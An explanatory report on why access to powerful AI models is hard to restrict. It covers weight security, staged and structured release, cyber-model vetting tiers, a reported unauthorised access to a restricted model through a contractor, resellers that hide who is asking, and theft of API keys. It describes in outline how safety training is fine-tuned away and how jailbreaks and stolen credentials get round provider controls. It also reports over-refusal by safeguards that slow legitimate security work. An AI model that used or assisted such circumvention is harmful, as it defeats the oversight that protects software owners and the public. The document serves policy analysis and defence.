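# Why it is hard to restrict who can run powerful AI models

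## What running a powerful model requires, and how outsiders get access

A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of these abilities help attackers as well as defenders. For example, the people who maintain a program can use a model to find flaws in it, but people who want to break into the program can use the model to find the same flaws. Some developers and governments therefore try to limit certain models, or certain functions of them, to chosen users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Whether such a restriction holds depends on what a person needs to run a model and who controls each of those things.

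### Training, running and the weights

Developers train a model by running a program that works through an enormous collection of examples, adjusting a long list of numbers to improve the model's predictions. When training ends, these numbers, called weights, are stored in a file. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means loading that file onto suitable chips and computing an answer to each request. This doesn't change the weights, so the same file can serve one user or millions.

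Training a powerful model costs far more than running it, which is called inference. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts inference at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, the words and parts of words by which providers bill use. A thousand tokens is about 750 words. At that rate, GPT-4's training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Heavy use can still be expensive. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one case in which a thief made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges, or about two dollars a request.

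This gap in price makes the weights the main thing to protect. Rebuilding a frontier model would take the chips, data and know-how that went into it. According to RAND, someone who already has the weights needs only enough computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. An expert might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

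Computing power, or compute, comes mostly from specialised chips. Few people own enough of them to run a frontier model, but cloud companies rent them out. Most users of AI never handle the weights. They use a hosted model, which stays on the computers of its provider or a cloud company, and reach it over the internet through a web page or an API, the interface by which a program sends requests and receives answers. Each request carries a credential, which may be a key, a password or a session token (a temporary pass, unrelated to the tokens used in billing). The credential ties the request to an account but does not prove who sent it.

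### What the provider keeps at each level of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the ways of sharing a model in seven steps, from most closed to most open. The first step covers models that outsiders cannot use at all, such as Google's Flamingo. The second covers models that people can use only through one application, such as the image generator Midjourney v7. The third covers models with an API, such as Claude 4, and the fourth covers models that customers can also fine-tune (train further on their own examples) through the API, such as GPT-5. At the fifth step the developer publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. The last two steps add the training data and code, with or without conditions on their use. For anyone trying to restrict a capability, the important divide is between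 the fourth and fifth steps, because from the fifth step on outsiders can have their own copy of the weights.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the controls a provider keeps while users can only send requests. The provider can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot unusual activity, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a user and withdraw the model altogether. Because everyone uses the same copy, a repaired safeguard applies to all of them at once.

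Fine-tuning through an API gives customers a little more control over how a model behaves. The customer supplies examples, and the provider trains a variant of the model on them and hosts it without releasing the weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections this way. The provider can still inspect the examples, monitor the variant and shut it down. Outside evaluators sometimes get deeper access than customers do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes black-box access, in which the tester only sends requests, from grey-box and white-box access, which expose progressively more of the model's interior. Even white-box access doesn't require giving testers the weights, since the developer can run their tools on its own machines and send back the results.

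Once a copy of the weights leaves the developer's servers, the developer cannot see what the holder asks the model, cap the number of requests, or cut off access by closing an account. Updates reach only those who choose to install them. The holder can also retrain the model to stop it refusing requests. Toh and Jain cite work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 2023 Meta model, using less than $200 of compute.

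Researchers have tried to build access restrictions into the model file, for example by encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only when the user supplies a secret key. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, reviewed several such methods and called control over software on the user's own machine an uphill struggle. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judged that the technology for models that run only on particular hardware, or that resist fine-tuning, still lacked working prototypes.

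Taking down a published file only partly helps. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing it from the big download sites is a real obstacle for casual users, but that a determined user will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA points out. Barnett and colleagues conclude that authorities worried about a model that already exists would have to restrict inference, which in practice means monitoring the chips.

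### Where the idea of restricting access came from

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, the learned numbers whose count measures a model's size. OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

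OpenAI used the nine months to study the risk. Four outside institutions examined the model under legal agreements, and the company watched online forums for signs of abuse. It found talk of misuse, mostly among people with little technical understanding, but no clear case of it. OpenAI acknowledged that this method could not detect the work of governments or sophisticated criminals. The delay also did not stop others from building similar models. Student researchers at two universities reproduced GPT-2 on their own. One decided against publishing, while another group released a similar model before OpenAI released its largest, partly to show that it could be done. When OpenAI first announced GPT-2, it did not know how soon others would catch up.

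Staged release gives people time, and the value of that time depends on how they use it. But it can't address misuse that appears after a model is published. Shevlane went further, arguing that limiting size was a very imprecise way to restrict dangerous uses, because the smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and that OpenAI had no control over any version once it was released. He classed the episode as selective disclosure of information and proposed an alternative, which he named structured access.

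Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a model is both a file, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which they can use. A developer can let people use the model without giving them the file. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version to escape the use controls. In Shevlane's view, publishing only part of the information about a model fails because no amount of it permits only the good uses. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but anyone who found a substitute for that code online had the complete chatbot.

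His main working example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered from 2020 only to approved users, through a web page and an API. OpenAI sorted proposed uses into generally safe ones, forbidden ones such as spam, and ones its staff would judge case by case. It could enforce these rules because it could see users' requests.

### What a restriction gives up

The drawbacks of restricting a model depend on the kind of restriction. Keeping the weights private while selling access to nearly everyone preserves most everyday uses, but rules out those that require a copy of the weights. The NTIA notes that hospitals and banks can run a published model without sending confidential records to its developer. Bengio and colleagues add that people can adapt it to languages that the big companies neglect or to narrow jobs such as legal drafting, and that institutions that could never pay hundreds of millions of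 dollars for training can study and build on it. More researchers can also look for flaws, though they may not find them. Toh and Jain, who oppose publishing frontier weights, accept most of these benefits and add that publication makes customers less dependent on a handful of suppliers.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, observes that limiting a model to a small group also shuts other people out of abilities that carry no danger. Within months of GPT-2's first release, for example, people were using its published versions to complete computer code, correct grammar and prototype a system that answered medical questions. Few of them would have had access if the model had been limited to selected partners.

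A company that decides who may use a capability also has power over everyone else, and it may have commercial reasons for its choices. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also doubts that open release spreads power as widely as its supporters suppose. For example, an employee gains nothing from workplace surveillance software that only the employer can use. This second point is a fair warning against assuming that access equals influence, but it does not make a company's decisions accountable. That would require the outside rules, which were still a proposal in 2022. The wider dispute over open weights is about how to weigh these losses against the harm that a freely available model could do.

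### Five routes for someone the provider has excluded

A person without permission to use a restricted model can try to use someone else's account or obtain a model of their own.

| Route | What the outsider obtains | Compute of one's own | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or borrowed identity | An account, or use of another person's | None | Monitor, limit, close the account |
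| Stolen credential | Use of a victim's account at the victim's expense | None | The same, once somebody notices |
| Copying through outputs | A different model with some of the original's abilities | For training and then for running | Monitor and limit the requests while the copying goes on |
| Leaked or stolen weights | The model itself | For running, owned or rented | Nothing over that copy |
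| Published weights | The model itself | For running, or none if another company hosts it | Nothing over that copy |

An outsider can open an account under a false name or go through someone the provider has already accepted. Resellers known as transfer stations make a business of this, passing customers' requests through their own accounts so that the provider sees only the reseller. An outsider with a stolen credential doesn't need to apply for an account and can run models at someone else's expense, which security specialists call LLMjacking. Whether access is resold or stolen, the model stays with the provider, which can end the abuse. Help Net Security describes a resale service, Jet Night, that announced several outages to its subscribers, probably because companies had discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys.

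In distillation, someone copies a model by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. This requires a legitimate or fraudulent account and compute for the training. The new model may be much less capable than the original, but the copier can keep it permanently.

Outsiders can also get the weights themselves through leaks or theft. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and publish the weights later, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, among the most capable models of their time. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of deliberate theft as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none has happened, since several national security experts told RAND that the great majority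 of attacks by well-resourced states never become public.

People can use a model with published weights without breaking into any system or even renting chips. *Beyond Release* (2025) shows third parties offering Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek v3 ready to use, alongside or instead of the models' developers. These hosts can monitor their own customers, but a customer who dislikes one host's rules can go to another or rent a bare server. Some criminals appear to prefer renting a server. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight studied criminal forums and found skilled actors turning to open-weight models on rented machines, where no AI provider reads their requests or bans their accounts.

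The column on compute matters for policy because a check on who rents chips can catch someone who has a model's weights but needs hardware to run them. The check doesn't catch someone who uses a false identity or a stolen key to access a provider's model, because that model already runs on the provider's chips.

Jailbreaking means using prompts to get around a model's safeguards. It is a different problem from the five routes, since a user with a valid account can do it. Bengio and colleagues mention one project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attempts against leading models. Restricting who can use a model is a separate task from restricting what it does, so an outsider who gets in with a stolen key still faces the safeguards.

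### Who tries, and with what

People who want a restricted capability differ in money, skill and patience. Researchers at RAND have sorted attacks into five classes by these measures. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, give the definitions:

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
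| 2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
| 4 | A hundred, from various professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | A thousand, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

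RAND first drew up the classes to judge threats to model weights, though the two lowest also include untargeted attacks, in which a hacker tries many victims and exploits whichever are vulnerable. The classes leave out motive. A curious individual will often give up when a website asks for a passport. A criminal wants a return on the effort and will pay for a stolen key if it costs less than the crime brings in. A budget of $1 million is far too small to train a frontier model, so the cost of training keeps the criminal from having one, but only while the weights remain secure. A company can afford a good deal of compute, but it has customers and assets to lose and a known legal address. It also needs access that will last for years, so distillation or published weights suit it better than a key that may stop working at any time. A state can place an employee inside a laboratory and wait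 for an opportunity.

Each barrier deters only some actors. An identity check deters people unwilling to lie to a company, and the price of chips deters people without money, but neither delays a government for long. Similarly, OpenAI expected its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 to affect mainly actors of low and middling ability. Actors can also get around some barriers by waiting rather than attacking. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so an actor who can wait may be able to download a model of comparable ability later.

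Attackers need less skill than the table suggests when defenders are careless. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted, twenty in the main workshop, judged some methods feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, such as using exposed credentials, exploiting faulty settings and deceiving staff. They were rating threats to a company's research secrets, and their ratings are opinions rather than counts of attacks, but the same weaknesses also give attackers access to accounts. People without the skill to break in can buy access instead. Help Net Security reports that Google's threat researchers saw one group break into companies' systems and another resell the access. Jet Night charges about $60 a month for an unlimited plan, and its subscribers don't need to know how to break into a cloud account or have a computer that could run the model.

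## Choosing and checking the users of a hosted model

A provider that wants only some people to use a capability has to define the capability, decide who qualifies, check that applicants are who they claim to be, and watch what they do afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI built such schemes in 2026 for models that can find and exploit software flaws, and both changed the terms several times that year.

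### Deciding what to restrict

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the reason. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it.

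OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why GPT-6 Astra became the first model with this rating. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. The expert tests are better evidence and match the threshold's wording more closely.

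OpenAI then released Astra widely and restricted only its advanced cyber functions. Ordinary users and approved testers can use the same model, but ordinary users get more refusals. Anthropic had taken a similar step in June with Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards that block or limit its answers in risky areas. The later Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

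Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview from ordinary users, including its harmless abilities. Restricting a single function lets them use the rest of a model, but it only works if the safeguards detect the forbidden requests. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's separate filters and monitoring have to catch the remaining one in twelve or so.

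### Sorting users into tiers

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing. They were eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not name the new members.

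On 6 October 2026 Anthropic opened a broader scheme to applicants and moved the Glasswing members into its top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, with these terms at the start of December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
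| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None |

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. By April the programme was expanding from a small pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced research and simulated attacks.

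The Blue and Red tiers differ greatly on the most dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available only through Red, completed 95.0%. An outsider who took over a Blue account would therefore get almost no extra help with these requests, although Blue removes filters that block less advanced security work.

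When OpenAI announced Astra's release in September, it gave the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and said that access through Blue would follow. But at the end of November, Blue users got fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation also had approval for Red, according to OpenAI's programme guide. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, required Red itself, and GPT-6 Cyber required Red plus another approval.

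### Checking identity, location and ownership

Anthropic requires individual applicants to have a physical passport, driving licence or identity card ready, and may ask them to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI checks government identity documents through the company Persona and considers other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

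These documents establish who someone is but not what they intend. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Graham Helton compares the checks to those that US law requires of banks, which verify a customer's identity and then carry out "due diligence". Anthropic's equivalent of due diligence is to ask for evidence of past work. A security-testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for reporting a flaw. A smaller firm without these must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates, and supply evidence such as a redacted report or a client reference.

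A criminal would find this evidence slow and expensive to assemble, but it is a better sign of competence than of honesty, and an honest firm can employ a dishonest tester. Anthropic therefore asks organisations in the upper two tiers to attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. These attestations are the customer's own statements, so they can be no more reliable than the customer's knowledge of its staff and systems.

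Location and ownership are harder to check than identity. An internet address suggests where a request comes from, and Anthropic can ban accounts used from unsupported locations, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI has also tightened its limits on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. But a company registered in a permitted country may have owners elsewhere, or a government may be able to force it to hand over its access. In an October version of its terms, Anthropic lists the legal environment and the risks of compelled access and diversion of the capability as possible grounds for refusal. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. No document can settle these questions, so Anthropic has to use its judgement. It reviews every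 application for its top tier with the US government.

Governments can also impose bans. On 12 June 2026 the White House banned all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off everyone. A ban by nationality is hard to apply to a company's account because employees of different nationalities may share it and their requests look the same. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval.

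### Protecting approved accounts and watching their use

An identity check is of little use if someone else can log in as the approved user. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) mentions a collection of allegedly stolen credentials for 20 million ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI therefore requires individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber who use its most capable cyber models to log in with a passkey or a physical security key from 1 June 2026. A passkey is a cryptographic credential that replaces a password, and a fake website can't trick the user into typing it in. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system resists such tricks. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) says that support staff cannot restore a lost account under this scheme, and that recovery by email or text message is switched off because a thief could use either.

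From 1 September OpenAI required individual members to keep the passkey on a physical device. Biometric Update reports that members who don't comply return to the standard level of access. Anthropic has concentrated on API keys, which programs use in place of a login. Until 15 December 2026 it accepts keys in its lowest tier if they expire within seven days, and after that date it no longer allows long-lived keys. GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

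None of these measures stops an approved user from asking a question on someone else's behalf. The companies deal with this mainly through contracts. OpenAI forbids members from reselling Daybreak access or submitting requests for outsiders. Anthropic allows an approved security firm to work for clients if the firm's own staff operate the model and the client sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

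Both companies are also extending access through partners. Partners in OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program can build its cyber models into their own security products and services, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes similar plans. The person who benefits from the model may then be one of the partner's customers, whom only the partner has checked.

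Providers also monitor use after approval. For Mythos models, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default so it can look for misuse. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk and looks at more of their past activity.

Some customers don't want a provider to store their confidential code. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring with zero data retention. The records stay on infrastructure the customer controls. In late November 2026 this system was not yet generally available, and some approved customers could use Mythos 5.2 without any retention. If Anthropic later suspected one of them of misuse, it would have no stored prompts to examine.

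### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised people had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a private Discord channel and were interested in unreleased AI models. They supported their claim to have access with screenshots and live demonstrations, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*.

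In Bloomberg's account, the group relied on one member who worked for a contractor and had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation. It also had information from a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'* explains that the group used this information and its knowledge of Anthropic's other models to guess where the model was hosted online. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to another supplier, LiteLLM, an open-source tool that hackers had compromised.

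The group reportedly used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. TechRadar relays the group's claim that it only wanted to test the model, and Tom's Hardware says the group chose such tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of Bloomberg's report, the group had used the model continuously and still had access about two weeks after the announcement. Bloomberg's source also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

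Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence of access beyond that environment. It did not confirm the date, the method or what the group did with the model. Jungco, in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, reported that the investigation was still open, that its full scope was unclear and that nobody had publicly identified the vendor. None of these accounts includes the outcome of the investigation.

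If Bloomberg's account is right, the outsiders got in through a company that worked for Anthropic, so the choice of Glasswing partners was not the problem. A provider therefore has to check its contractors as carefully as its customers. It also can't rely on hiding a model's web address, because former staff, suppliers and thieves may know its naming conventions and be able to guess the address.

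### How transfer stations hide the person asking

People in countries that a provider doesn't serve can't simply open an account, but they can buy access from a transfer station, which resells the use of accounts it already holds. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA described a grey market in these services. The agencies said that transfer stations defeat both geographic limits and attempts to trace requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They were mainly concerned with distillation, but transfer stations can hide any kind of use.

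Suppose a station has 50 accounts and 1,000 customers. For each question, the provider sees the name, payment details and network address of the account that forwarded it, which belong to the station or to someone working with it. Each account forwards questions from many customers, and one customer's questions may be spread over many accounts, so the provider can't easily tell what any one person is doing. If the provider closes one account, the station can use the other 49.

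A better check at sign-up would not solve this. Even if the provider correctly identifies the person who opens the account, someone else may ask the question months later and deal only with the station. A hardware key has the same limitation, because it shows that the account holder's device was present at login but not who wrote the question.

The provider can instead look for signs of pooling in the traffic, such as requests on one account from many network addresses. The agencies list this among the methods they observed. But a large company's account may also include requests from hundreds of people in several countries, so a strict rule would also flag honest customers. Restricted tiers are harder for a transfer station to use, because a limit of 25 or 75 users makes heavy traffic stand out and a list of approved addresses forces the station to work through an approved organisation's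 network. The agencies' warning concerns ordinary access to models such as Claude and GPT, and does not show that transfer stations have gained access to the restricted tiers.

### Why a longer list of users is harder to protect

Even if every approved user is honest, some may lose control of their accounts. As an illustration with an invented rate, suppose each user has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* users get through the year safely is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

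| Approved users | Chance of at least one compromise in a year | Average number of compromises |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 5 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 10 |

Glasswing could grow to roughly the size in the middle row. About 200 organisations had access in June, and the top tier now allows each organisation up to 25 users, which would make 5,000 people in total if every place were filled. To keep the risk for 10,000 users at 33%, a provider would have to reduce each user's risk 25-fold, to 0.004% a year. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber capabilities. At the invented rate, 200,000 users would mean about 200 compromises a year.

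Users are not independent. They share login services, contractors and software, so one breach can expose many of them at once. In the extreme case, all 400 users depend on one supplier with a 0.1% annual chance of a breach that would expose every account. The chance of any compromise is then 0.1% a year, rather than the 33% for independent users, but the average number of compromised accounts is 0.4 a year in both cases. Assuming independence can therefore overstate how often breaches happen and understate how many accounts a breach could expose. Mercor, which held data from several AI developers, is an example of a shared supplier that was breached.

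The calculation uses one rate for everyone, but attackers look for the weakest user, and once a method works on one organisation they can try it on others with similar systems. The calculation also counts only customers, whereas the outsiders in the Mythos case reportedly came in through a contractor.

### Whether monitoring makes up for a failed check

A provider can shut down a compromised account quickly. In June, Anthropic disabled two models for all users within days of the White House's order. Identifying which account to shut down is much harder.

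Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, so their requests can be identical, and the provider has to judge from context whether the user has permission to test a program. An intruder can also avoid suspicious requests altogether, as the Mythos group reportedly did. The group had access for two weeks, so monitoring had apparently not stopped it by then, but that is little evidence of how Anthropic would have dealt with a series of obvious attacks.

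Closing an account also doesn't take back what the user has already learned or built with the model, and building a working attack may not take long. A customer quoted in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6-Cyber said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. A testimonial in a company's own announcement is weak evidence of the model's usual speed, but it suggests that even a day of unnoticed access could be valuable.

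Monitoring is therefore most useful against people who need access for a long time or make many requests. A reseller, for example, has to keep serving its customers, and each day of traffic gives the provider another chance to detect it. Monitoring is much less useful against someone who wants one exploit for one target, so there the provider depends more on refusals, which stop a harmful answer before anyone receives it.

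### What the checks cost legitimate users

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high rates of refusal from frontier models. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might slow or stop tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially when the model works on its own for a long time.

Approval can remove much of this friction, and for some people it is quick. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) describes being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon. OpenAI's members could also buy two security keys for only $68. But an organisation that needs Red Team Access from Anthropic may wait more than two weeks, which is a long time if it is trying to find a system's flaws before attackers do. Independent researchers can't apply for that tier, however skilled they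 are. A new firm may also struggle to show the track record that an established competitor has.

These burdens are easier to justify when someone asks a model to build an attack on a well-protected system than when they ask it to review their own code. Anthropic and OpenAI leave ordinary code review open to everyone and ask for more evidence as the work becomes more dangerous. This limits the burden on most users if the filters can tell the two kinds of work apart.

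Choosing who can use their models already gives AI companies power in the security business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has joined talent, data and infrastructure as a source of competitive advantage. OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. In December 2026 the two companies still ran their own programmes, and Anthropic's terms allowed it to restrict or withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion if it saw activity that broke its policies.

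## Protecting keys and accounts from theft

Even if a customer passes every check and follows every rule, anyone who steals the customer's key can send requests to the model in the customer's name. In May 2024 researchers at Sysdig, a cloud security company, described such a case and called it LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) the thieves wanted. A trade has since grown up around it. In late 2026 Jamie Collier of the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, said that his team had seen only a few incidents at the start of the year and now saw a whole ecosystem, according to *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026), an article on the Polish business site Infor.pl.

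### Why a stolen key works

A provider's system answers a request if its API key is valid and bills the customer who owns the key, even if someone else sent the request. Many providers also set no limit on how much an account can use. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, they do this to avoid interrupting work whose volume is hard to predict, and they add up the charges at the end of a billing period. A thief may therefore be able to use a stolen key for weeks before the customer sees an invoice.

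A thief can also use the victim's standing with the provider to get more access. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes a May 2026 attack that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. The attacker had a long-lived key to a company's cloud account, but the account didn't yet have access to the AI models. The attacker gave it more permissions and, because it was a genuine customer's account, easily completed the cloud service's requirements for model access. The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service's rate limits slowed the traffic.

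Attackers can run AI models through a company's cloud account even if the company has never used AI. Help Net Security reports that in several incidents handled by Google's investigators at Mandiant, the attackers turned on AI services that were off when they broke into the victim's account. This works for models that a cloud company offers to all its customers. If a model requires separate approval, attackers can use it only if the victim already has that approval or they can obtain it in the victim's name.

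### From theft to resale

Some keys become public by accident, usually because a developer leaves one in code that anyone can read. Thieves take others using fake login pages, malicious software packages that developers install, or malware that collects saved passwords. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約*, a Japanese account of a Google report from September 2026, adds that newer malware of this kind also searches developers' computers for the settings of their AI tools, which often contain paid keys in readable form.

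The thief most often starts with a credential for the victim's cloud account and uses it to reach the AI services. Attackers generally get into cloud systems this way. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) found that a compromised identity played a part in 83% of compromises, counting all kinds of attack and not only LLMjacking.

The thief then tests the credentials. In Sysdig's first case, the attackers had a program that checked keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the big cloud companies, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024). The program checked what each key could do and how much use the account allowed, but sent the models no real prompts. A seller would need those details to list the keys for sale.

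A reseller puts working stolen keys behind a single gateway. Customers pay the reseller and send requests to the gateway, which forwards each one with a stolen key the customers never see. Google calls these services LLM Mixers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. They overlap with transfer stations. Unit 42 found that many transfer stations rely on stolen credentials because they would lose money if they bought access at full price and resold it at a discount.

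In some cases Unit 42 handled, a transfer station was using a key within minutes of someone accidentally exposing it. Sellers replace accounts that providers close. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, says that some sellers promise a free replacement if a buyer's account stops working. A seller can keep that promise only with a steady supply of other people's accounts.

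In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a US federal court in Virginia. In February 2025 it named four of them, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as members of a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleged that the group had collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to get into its Azure OpenAI service, and resold the access with instructions for making forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities. A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website it considered central to the operation. A lawsuit can identify the people behind a service and take away their website, but it is hard to bring defendants in four jurisdictions before one court, and other groups can resell stolen access in the same way.

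### What the thefts have cost

The published figures have grown since 2024, but they measure different things.

| Case | Size | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| First case, May 2024 (The Hacker News) | Over $46,000 a day | What such an attack could cost |
| Later attacks, September 2024 (Sysdig) | Over $100,000 a day | What an attack could cost |
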